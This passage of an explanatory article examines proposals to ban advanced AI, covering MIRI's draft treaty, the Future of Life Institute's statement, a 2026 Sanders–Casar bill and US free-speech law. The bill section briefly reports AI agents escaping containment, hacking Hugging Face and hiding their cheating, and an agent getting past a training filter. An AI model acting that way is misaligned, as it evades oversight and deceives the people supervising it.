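# Can a Government Permanently Ban Building Advanced AI? The Law, the Feasibility and the Cost

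## The argument for a ban without an end date

Proposals to ban advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make it unlawful to build AI systems beyond a certain level of ability. Most supporters of a ban fear that such systems would escape human control and kill everyone. The fear of losing control is older than the AI industry. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said of thinking machines that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, 2024). The demand that governments stop the work is much newer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model (recounted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For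 Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition with no end date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that some people want the halt to be permanent.

### What a ban would cover

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define it by the danger it poses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a superintelligence as any AI good enough at thinking to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition makes every superintelligence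 capable of destroying humanity, so the remaining dispute is whether a machine that beats people at mathematics, law and programming would be one. Advanced AI is a looser term for everything a ban might cover, up to and including superintelligence.

Engineers train such a system rather than writing it line by line. A computer works through a vast amount of data and keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, until the outputs score well. People cannot read the finished weights as prose, which is a large part of why they argue about safety. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations. Aguirre says that GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations and that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years.

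Since this arithmetic needs specialised chips, which few companies make, a regulator can try to control AI through a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement sets the limit for new training at 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, and about thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. MIRI's way of enforcing a ban on superintelligence would therefore also stop the training of much weaker systems.

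There are three kinds of halt, and people who argue about "a ban" often mean different ones. A pause has an end date, or a condition that its supporters expect developers to meet soon. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of six months. An indefinite moratorium has no end date, but governments may lift it once a stated exit condition is met, meaning a rule about what developers must show and to whom. The October 2025 statement calls for this kind of halt, and the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives its two conditions as "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A permanent ban has neither an end date nor an exit condition. Campaigners' labels do not reliably distinguish the three (Aguirre wants an "indefinite hard limit"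 on compute and writes "Not now, perhaps not ever"), so readers have to check the text of each proposal, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for an exit condition.

### The argument in four lines

The case for a ban with no end date goes like this:

1. Building superintelligence would kill everyone.
2. No available test can show in advance that a given system is safe.
3. Nobody may impose that outcome on everyone else.
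4. Therefore nobody may build superintelligence, for as long as premises 1 and 2 hold.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which Yudkowsky and Soares base on how developers make these systems. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they argue that training grows a machine whose drives "relate only tangentially to its operator's intentions", and that a vastly superhuman machine of that sort goes wrong by default. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, rejects this outright, calling the runaway machine a "persistent trope of science fiction". A danger can appear in fiction and still be real, so that objection also needs an argument about the machines themselves. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us but complains that the book leaves other assumptions undefended.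 This criticism seems more useful, because premise 1 says that a superintelligence would kill us, and showing that it could is the easier part of the case.

Without premise 2, a developer could agree that most superintelligences would be lethal but claim an exemption from the ban because its own had passed inspection.

Premise 3 is the moral one, and it is narrower than a general dislike of risk. In *Are you anti-technology?* Yudkowsky and Soares accept that informed volunteers may gamble with their own lives, and they even defend the coal smoke that gave Londoners lung cancer while the country industrialised. They object to gambling with the entire species. Hardly anyone would dispute that if death were certain, though a few people do. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether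 it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

The four lines include no date. The ban lasts as long as premises 1 and 2 remain true, so anyone arguing for a permanent ban has to show that both premises will always be true.

### Lethal by which method, and how probably?

If superintelligence would kill everyone however people built it and however much they learned first, premise 1 would never lapse and the ban should be permanent. An essay in Scientific American comes close to this view, claiming that "there is no solution" to the problem of controlling AI. It relies on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot understand how AI works now or predict what it will do, let alone when it is smarter. But being unable to predict what a machine will do does not show that it will kill everyone, so that claim needs its own support.

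Yudkowsky and Soares's caution about safety proofs also applies to proofs that AI cannot be controlled. They describe the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a third cell and so alters the third, although the circuit diagram rules this out. Proofs about idealised machines can fail for real ones, which should lower confidence in a proof that control is impossible as much as in a proof that a system is safe.

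The impossibility claim, even if accepted in full, is a weaker reason for a permanent ban than it seems. If no safe method exists, no developer could ever meet an exit condition that truly required safety, so a moratorium would last as long as a permanent ban. The two laws would differ in effect only if somebody made a mistake. Officials who were wrong or under pressure could lift a moratorium and let developers build a lethal machine, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force even after the danger had gone.

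MIRI's version of premise 1 is that superintelligence is lethal if built by present methods. Its *Summary* describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI "using present methods". The full report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes the book's thesis, which covers "anything remotely like current techniques". Once methods have changed enough, premise 1 no longer applies, so the argument supports an indefinite moratorium.

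The same report also covers the case where the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent. Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2025 debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control above 90 percent if companies may release whatever they like. He cited a calculation he had made with three graduate students, in which a popular plan to have weaker AIs supervise stronger ones failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since humans could lose control and survive, but that hardly explains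 a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude.

Once premise 1 contains a probability, premise 3 also has to change, because people impose small risks of death on strangers every time they drive. It becomes a rule that nobody may impose more than a certain amount of risk, and someone has to set that limit. A halt justified this way ends when the risk falls below the limit.

So of the three meanings only "lethal by any method" gives a permanent ban.

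### An unlimited treaty from people who want superintelligence someday

Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence points to "global suicide" if anyone builds superintelligence, and that a government which understood this would want a treaty against it out of self-interest. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they concede that a reckless state might try its luck if AI offered a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Their draft treaty would commit states not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to accept inspections and, as a last resort, military strikes on sites where someone is building it. Its closing article begins, "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration."

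Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that "humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday", although their proposal sounds like a permanent ban and many readers take it for one. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky adds that they would both consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and he calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. A footnote in the book, reproduced in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, describes life from Earth eventually going forth to "fill the stars with fun and wonder".

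The draft treaty's "unlimited duration" is compatible with a ban that eventually ends, because the phrase means only that the treaty does not expire by itself. It is ordinary treaty language, which the draft's annotations trace to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and the parties would review the treaty every three years and could amend it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years "might well be enough". In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they say that humanity does not need to delay superintelligence forever, and that after several decades it would have to deal with other changes anyway, such as genetic engineering that produces much smarter people. Those people are central to the plan because they might do the safety research that today's scientists cannot.

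The plan lacks a clear exit condition. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for mathematical proof of safety, which they think impossible, and they deliberately left out of the treaty any agreed vision of how development could resume. A commenter under *New report*, the LessWrong forum post announcing MIRI's agreement, answered this complaint by pointing to the international body that could change the rules. But a procedure for changing the rules does not define what would count as safe. Under the book's draft, any single state can block an amendment to the treaty's purpose, although officials can adjust thresholds by majority vote. Yudkowsky and Soares intend a moratorium, but their draft is closer to a permanent ban, because one government could keep it in force after the rest of the world had concluded that the danger was over.

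### Can anyone show safety without building the thing?

Dean Ball objects to the exit condition. He told Tegmark in Shapira's debate that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it; "You have to build at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting. A ban forbids that, so either nobody ever meets the condition, or governments exempt one approved group, which then holds a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. Ball's worst case is tyranny, and he thinks a project run by the bodies that already control armies and police could lead to it. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his original post, in which he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

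This objection does not apply to a permanent ban, because a law that never lets anyone build superintelligence needs no approved builder. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that the "until proven safe" part worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

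Tegmark replied that companies in other industries already have to show that their products are safe before going ahead. Before a company may even start building a nuclear reactor, he said, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. He argued that an AI company could likewise make a quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the government, and that the law would not have to define superintelligence. Ball answered that regulators approve an aircraft largely by checking its parts against specific standards, such as one for the alloy in a turbine blade, and that nobody knows the equivalent standards for a system that does everything.

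Ball has the stronger argument here. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk because they know the physics and have failure rates from pumps and valves they have already run. No comparable knowledge exists for minds smarter than their makers. But his objection proves less than he wants it to, because "big parts of it" is not all of it, and research on weaker systems may show whether a method of control keeps working as ability grows. MIRI's agreement leaves room for such research, because the treaty body could authorise specialised training runs for safety purposes. The standard also need not be proof. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk.

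If the reply fails completely, and no one can tell whether a superintelligence is lethal until it is built, then premise 2 stays true and the moratorium never ends, whatever its drafters intended. One of Mowshowitz's readers suspected this and asked whether any technology since fire had met the statement's two conditions.

### What a permanent ban gives up

People who would pursue AI despite the risk can make the same argument against a permanent ban, because it would also rule out forever any cures and other benefits that only superintelligence could bring. The ban is justified only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth losing those benefits.

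In a rough expected-value calculation, let B be the benefit of a superintelligence that goes well, L the loss if it kills everyone, and p the chance of that loss. Building beats never building when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss is ten times the benefit, the cut-off is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. A permanent ban is then the best policy only if p will stay above the cut-off forever, or if nobody will ever be able to tell that it has dropped. Otherwise a moratorium is better, because it avoids the same catastrophe now and keeps B within reach, unless the losses from waiting are too great. The calculation assumes that people agree on how to measure B and L, which they don't, and it leaves out whether anyone has the right to take this risk for others.

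Supporters of a halt reply that B is smaller than it looks. Aguirre thinks humanity can have "nearly all of the benefits we really want" from systems below his limit. Tegmark cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps in the search for drugs, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. For people dying now, Yudkowsky recommends gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow medical AI and, if those fail, preserving their brains until medicine can revive them. He says haste would not help them because a rogue superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky's answer works well for a moratorium but less well for a permanent ban, which might rule out the technology needed to revive the preserved brains.

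People with different estimates of p, B and L will reach different verdicts without being irrational or wicked. Matthew Barnett makes this point in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). Developers would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else, so he thinks they race because they estimate growth and danger differently, not because each gains at the others' expense. Sharpe would wait until people are far more confident that AGI is safe.

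If a government is convinced by these arguments, may it forbid citizens to do research, publish results and use their own computers because of a danger that has not yet occurred? Can it bind later governments? As chips and methods improve, could inspectors still find a forbidden project in thirty years, or eighty? How should the government weigh a cure for someone who is ill today against the lives of people who may never be born? And who has to agree before it either runs the risk or gives up the benefits permanently?

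## What the proposed bans say

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in the United States Congress that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Sanders is an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) has two main parts, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which cover different systems. The pause would end once a new federal department has safety rules in place. The ban has no end date or exit condition, so it is permanent in the strict sense, and it goes further than what Yudkowsky and Soares say they want. Headlines tend to merge the two parts. For example, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban that "would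 pause advanced AI".

### A pause that ends when a department opens

The pause applies to systems that take 10^25 operations or more to train. That is roughly Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, the best model of early 2023. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models above the same threshold take on extra duties but may keep building them.

The bill would not automatically switch off the chatbots people use today. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* predicts that it would affect the next generation of models, which might come out more slowly. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

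Development could resume once a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need a licence, and would have to submit a plan and wait for authorisation before beginning development. The department would monitor the system at every stage, with scientific advice from a board of experts, and would decide whether the company could release it. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

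So the pause ends with an administrative event, and nobody has to show that advanced AI has become any safer. This gives a lot of power to the president, who would nominate the head of the department. A president who disliked the law could end the pause by filling the post quickly and accepting minimal rules, while one who wanted the pause to last could leave the post empty. Even with goodwill on all sides, setting up the department would take a while. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened early the next year, but it mostly took over existing agencies, and AI has few of those.

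The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Ending that halt would therefore take another statute, whereas the September bill leaves the decision to officials.

### Which machines would be illegal for good

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, available in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only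 systems that exceed human performance "across most domains".

A machine about as good as an ordinary office worker at a wide range of tasks would arguably have met the first test. To meet the second, it has to be better than people at most things. Neither test specifies which people, and the average adult is a much lower standard than the best specialist in each field. This vagueness may also be a constitutional problem. Both tests are easier to meet than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires a system to outperform all humans at nearly everything, so a company could break the Act with a machine that the statement's signatories would not call superintelligent.

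Under the bill's second test, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, although disempowering humanity is easier than destroying it. Meeting either test is enough, so a system that could hack well enough to bring down the government would be illegal even if it could do nothing else well. A highly intelligent system would also be illegal even if it always followed instructions.

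The sponsors' own reasons for the ban don't seem to cover the obedient machine. Sanders says he wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban "AI systems too powerful to control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). If control is the problem, the ban should exempt a superintelligence that people could reliably control, but it doesn't. Sanders and Casar could answer with premise 2, that nobody can check whether a given system is controllable. That may well be true today, but perhaps not in a hundred years. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, seems to have a shorter period in mind. He said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,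 2026).

A better argument for the permanent wording is that it changes who can lift the ban. Any later Congress can repeal a statute, so "permanent" here means only that the law does not end by itself. If the bill had an exit condition, an agency could declare that developers had met it, and companies could start building. Without one, lifting the ban requires getting a new law through both chambers and past the president. Someone who worries about officials giving in to pressure might prefer the permanent ban for that reason alone, even if they hope it ends someday. The drawback is that a deadlocked Congress might never lift it.

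### The precursor list

The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is the part most likely to trouble companies soon. Roll Call reports that they include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. The sponsors' summaries also list subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

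Some of these abilities seem to exist already. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited a July 2026 incident in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If this counts as deception under the bill, the precursor rules would apply from the day it took effect.

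What would happen to a system with precursor characteristics is less clear. Roll Call describes a ban on these systems, while Tom's Guide describes restrictions on some of them. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company could presumably keep a model if it trained the dangerous ability out. The summary provides no such option for superintelligence itself, only destruction.

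Deception is the difficult item on the list because poker programs have to bluff, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. The law's scope would depend heavily on how the department defined deception. Under a strict reading, a law meant for superintelligence would also cover a large part of current AI.

### Prison, forfeiture and other countries

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside any company, who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a junior engineer who did not know what the company was building should face little risk of prison. The bill also provides for a 10-year exclusion from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets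 connected with a violation. Sanders and Casar call the sanction for companies a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

If superintelligence would kill everyone, penalties for building it can help only by deterring people or stopping them early, because no one would be left to impose them afterward. Sanders and Casar therefore extend the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans. Forfeiture may deter a large company more than prison does, since investors lose their money whether or not a prosecutor can show which executive was reckless.

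Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The bill would also make it United States policy to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world, through coordination with allies, export controls and other measures. The domestic pause and ban would apply even if all these efforts failed.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection to the pause is strong, because a rival could use the time to catch up, but its strength against the ban depends on premise 1. If superintelligence kills everyone, China gains nothing by building it first. A Chinese government that put the risk at Ball's 0.01 percent would still expect to gain, and an American law cannot change that estimate.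 Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits to AI that would include a ban on superintelligence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue after the summit.

### A statute, a sentence and a treaty

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls, in a single sentence, for a ban that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute did not specify a regulator, penalties or a way to decide when scientists have agreed. Leaving these out probably helped it collect signatures from people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who would be unlikely to agree on the design of a federal agency, but nobody could enforce the statement as it stands. Sanders and Casar's bill supplies most of the missing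 details. It also drops both conditions for lifting the ban, which gives anyone who signed the statement because its ban was conditional a reason to oppose the bill.

MIRI's draft is an international treaty that the United States and China would lead. The 2025 version would limit training runs to 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. States would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips introduced in 2022) and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. The draft also restricts some research, including work on more efficient training methods. These methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a limit on operations alone would become weaker every year.

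The treaty and the Act differ most in what remains after the first few years. MIRI's limit on training stays in force until the parties change it. The Act's figure of 10^25 triggers a pause, and once the pause ends a company may train a far larger model if the department authorises it. The only absolute ban left is on superintelligence, which the Act defines by what a system can do. Inspectors cannot fully observe that until the system is at least partly trained. This is a serious weakness for anyone who accepts premise 1, because officials would be approving ever more capable systems and trying to stop just before the lethal one. Compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can estimate it from the plans before training begins.

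MIRI's limit would also stop many harmless systems, which Sanders and Casar would let companies go on building under licence.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Exit condition | Penalty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's pause | Development of the most advanced systems | 10^25 operations | The new department is running and has rules and model reviews | Up to 20 years in prison, 10-year exclusion from the industry, forfeiture | Temporary, with no fixed date |
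| The Act's ban | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | None | As for the pause | Permanent, unless Congress repeals it |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | No compute limit | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | None | Until both conditions hold |
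| MIRI's draft agreement | Large new training runs and some research | 10^24 operations | No defined test, but the parties can change the rules | Action by other states, with military strikes as a last resort | Unlimited |

The proposals could work together, because a treaty binds governments and each government then needs its own law to bind its companies. The Act could be that law in the United States, though Congress would have to cut the Act's threshold to a tenth and keep the Act in force after the pause. Both proposals also face the separate problem of whether inspectors could detect violations for decades.

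### What the United States does instead

President Trump opposes all of these proposals. "We will only encourage superintelligence", he told the United Nations General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Common Dreams infers from his remarks that he did not know the word has a specific meaning. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and he has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in government documents, where the term may therefore refer to any AI.

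The Trump administration relies on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a process through which developers can choose to share their most advanced models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. An auditor might catch carelessness, but a company could follow the accord perfectly and still build superintelligence.

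Some companies also stopped parts of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, and the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI decides when it has met that condition, and no competitor has to stop in the meantime.

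The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argued on 3 September that such promises are worthless. It said that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of systems it could not operate safely, that Meta had said it would "stop development", and that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards. The office claimed that none of them had taken "meaningful steps" to honour these commitments. The claim is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training in August. It is stronger against Anthropic, which dropped its pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and the world is hardly safer if a rival builds the same system a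 few months later. This is the best argument for a law, and it applies to competition between countries as well as between companies.

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Act. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others who worry about AI would not go so far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

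The bill was always unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reports that it has remained in committee. Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make it a priority if they win back both chambers. Pending bills lapse when the new Congress opens in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it even if Democrats win control in the elections of 3 November 2026. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

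## Free speech and the freedom to do research in United States law

If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an AI company would sue and would probably argue that building a language model is a form of speech. The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts have applied this protection to films, instrumental music, flag burning and, in some circumstances, computer programs.

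A ban could forbid training a model, releasing one to the public, or publishing research about how to train one. The Act would cover the first two, since it makes it a crime to develop, deploy or distribute superintelligence. MIRI's draft agreement also restricts some research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out which AI restrictions would survive in court. Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at MIRI. They point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The older cases suggest that judges would accept a ban on training much more readily than a ban on publishing.

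### Programs as expression and as machinery

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Federal law treated encryption software as a munition, so Bernstein needed a government licence to publish it. He complained that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm". A district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, by two votes to one. The majority compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs, according to Lawfare, and rejected the government's argument that its rules targeted only the program's ability to run.

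*Bernstein* is the case people usually cite for the claim that code is speech, but it has almost no binding force. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion on procedural grounds, as Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* mentions, and the dispute never reached the Supreme Court. The judges had also expressly declined to address object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Mark and Scher overstate the holding when they write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. The error matters because their argument about model weights depends on the comparison with object code.

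Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The judges added that courts should also consider what a program can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules restricting such programs were valid.

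*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government. Eric Corley published a magazine for hackers, and its website carried DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but ruled against Corley, reasoning that the law addressed what DeCSS does to a DVD, regardless of what it might also teach a programmer. The court upheld an order that forbade him to post the program or knowingly link to it.

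Later courts have mostly followed this approach. They have upheld the indictment of an engineer for exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor, and restrictions on files that help people make untraceable guns. Mark and Scher observe that judges disagree about whether software is speech, but that in each of these cases they found the government's interest strong enough to justify the restrictions. The Second Circuit had gone further in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), holding that a trading program was not speech as its makers sold it, because customers were supposed to obey its buy and sell signals without thinking.

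### When a law restricts speech by accident

The reasoning in *Corley* goes back to a burnt draft card. In 1966 David O'Brien set fire to his on the steps of a South Boston courthouse, to protest against the Vietnam War. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, published by a free-speech organisation, recounts how the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and set out a test for laws that restrict expressive conduct. Such a law is valid if:

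1. the government has the constitutional power to make it;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
4. it restricts speech no more than the interest requires.

O'Brien lost because the government had punished him for destroying a card it needed to run the draft. It could also have punished someone who burned his card to keep warm rather than to protest.

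The third condition matters most because it helps determine how strictly judges review a law. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is content-based, and judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which is roughly O'Brien's test, and often survives. Scientific American gives the example of a city that limits the volume of outdoor music, which it may do for all amplified music but not for one genre.

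### Orders not to publish

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, and they are even harder for the government to defend than content-based laws that punish people for speech afterwards.

The rule against prior restraint dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a Minneapolis scandal sheet that abused Jews and accused officials of protecting gangsters, and a state court shut it down as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, saying that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent "previous restraints upon publication". Minnesota could still punish Near for libel after publication. The justices also allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

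Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It lost by six votes to three, although the documents were secret and the country was still at war. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying research achieves little by itself, because the government still needs a judge to enforce the classification against a publisher. To win, they write, the government must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

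Those words come from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. The Court's own short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers often treat Stewart's phrase as the test, but no majority adopted it in that case, so a judge facing a new kind of danger would have some room to depart from it.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing "The H-Bomb Secret", an article by Howard Morland. Warren did not think that readers could build a bomb from it at home, but he feared that it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war that left nobody alive to exercise any right. This is very close to the argument for banning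 superintelligence. His order did not last long. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing the information, and no higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right.

Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist working alone, with no access to government files, could in principle have an idea that she was not allowed to publish. *Progressive* is the only case in which a court has directly considered whether this is constitutional. Prosecutors seldom use the Act, partly because a public trial could expose more secrets. When Ben-Ami Kadish passed about 150 documents to an Israeli agent, some containing restricted nuclear data, prosecutors charged him with espionage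 instead.

Mark and Scher see the Act as the precedent for classifying AI research, but their best evidence that secrecy works predates it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues chose to withhold results that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that carbon would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding that result may have delayed them by years. But Szilard's colleagues withheld their work voluntarily, so there was no legal restraint for anyone to challenge.

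### What Mark and Scher expect

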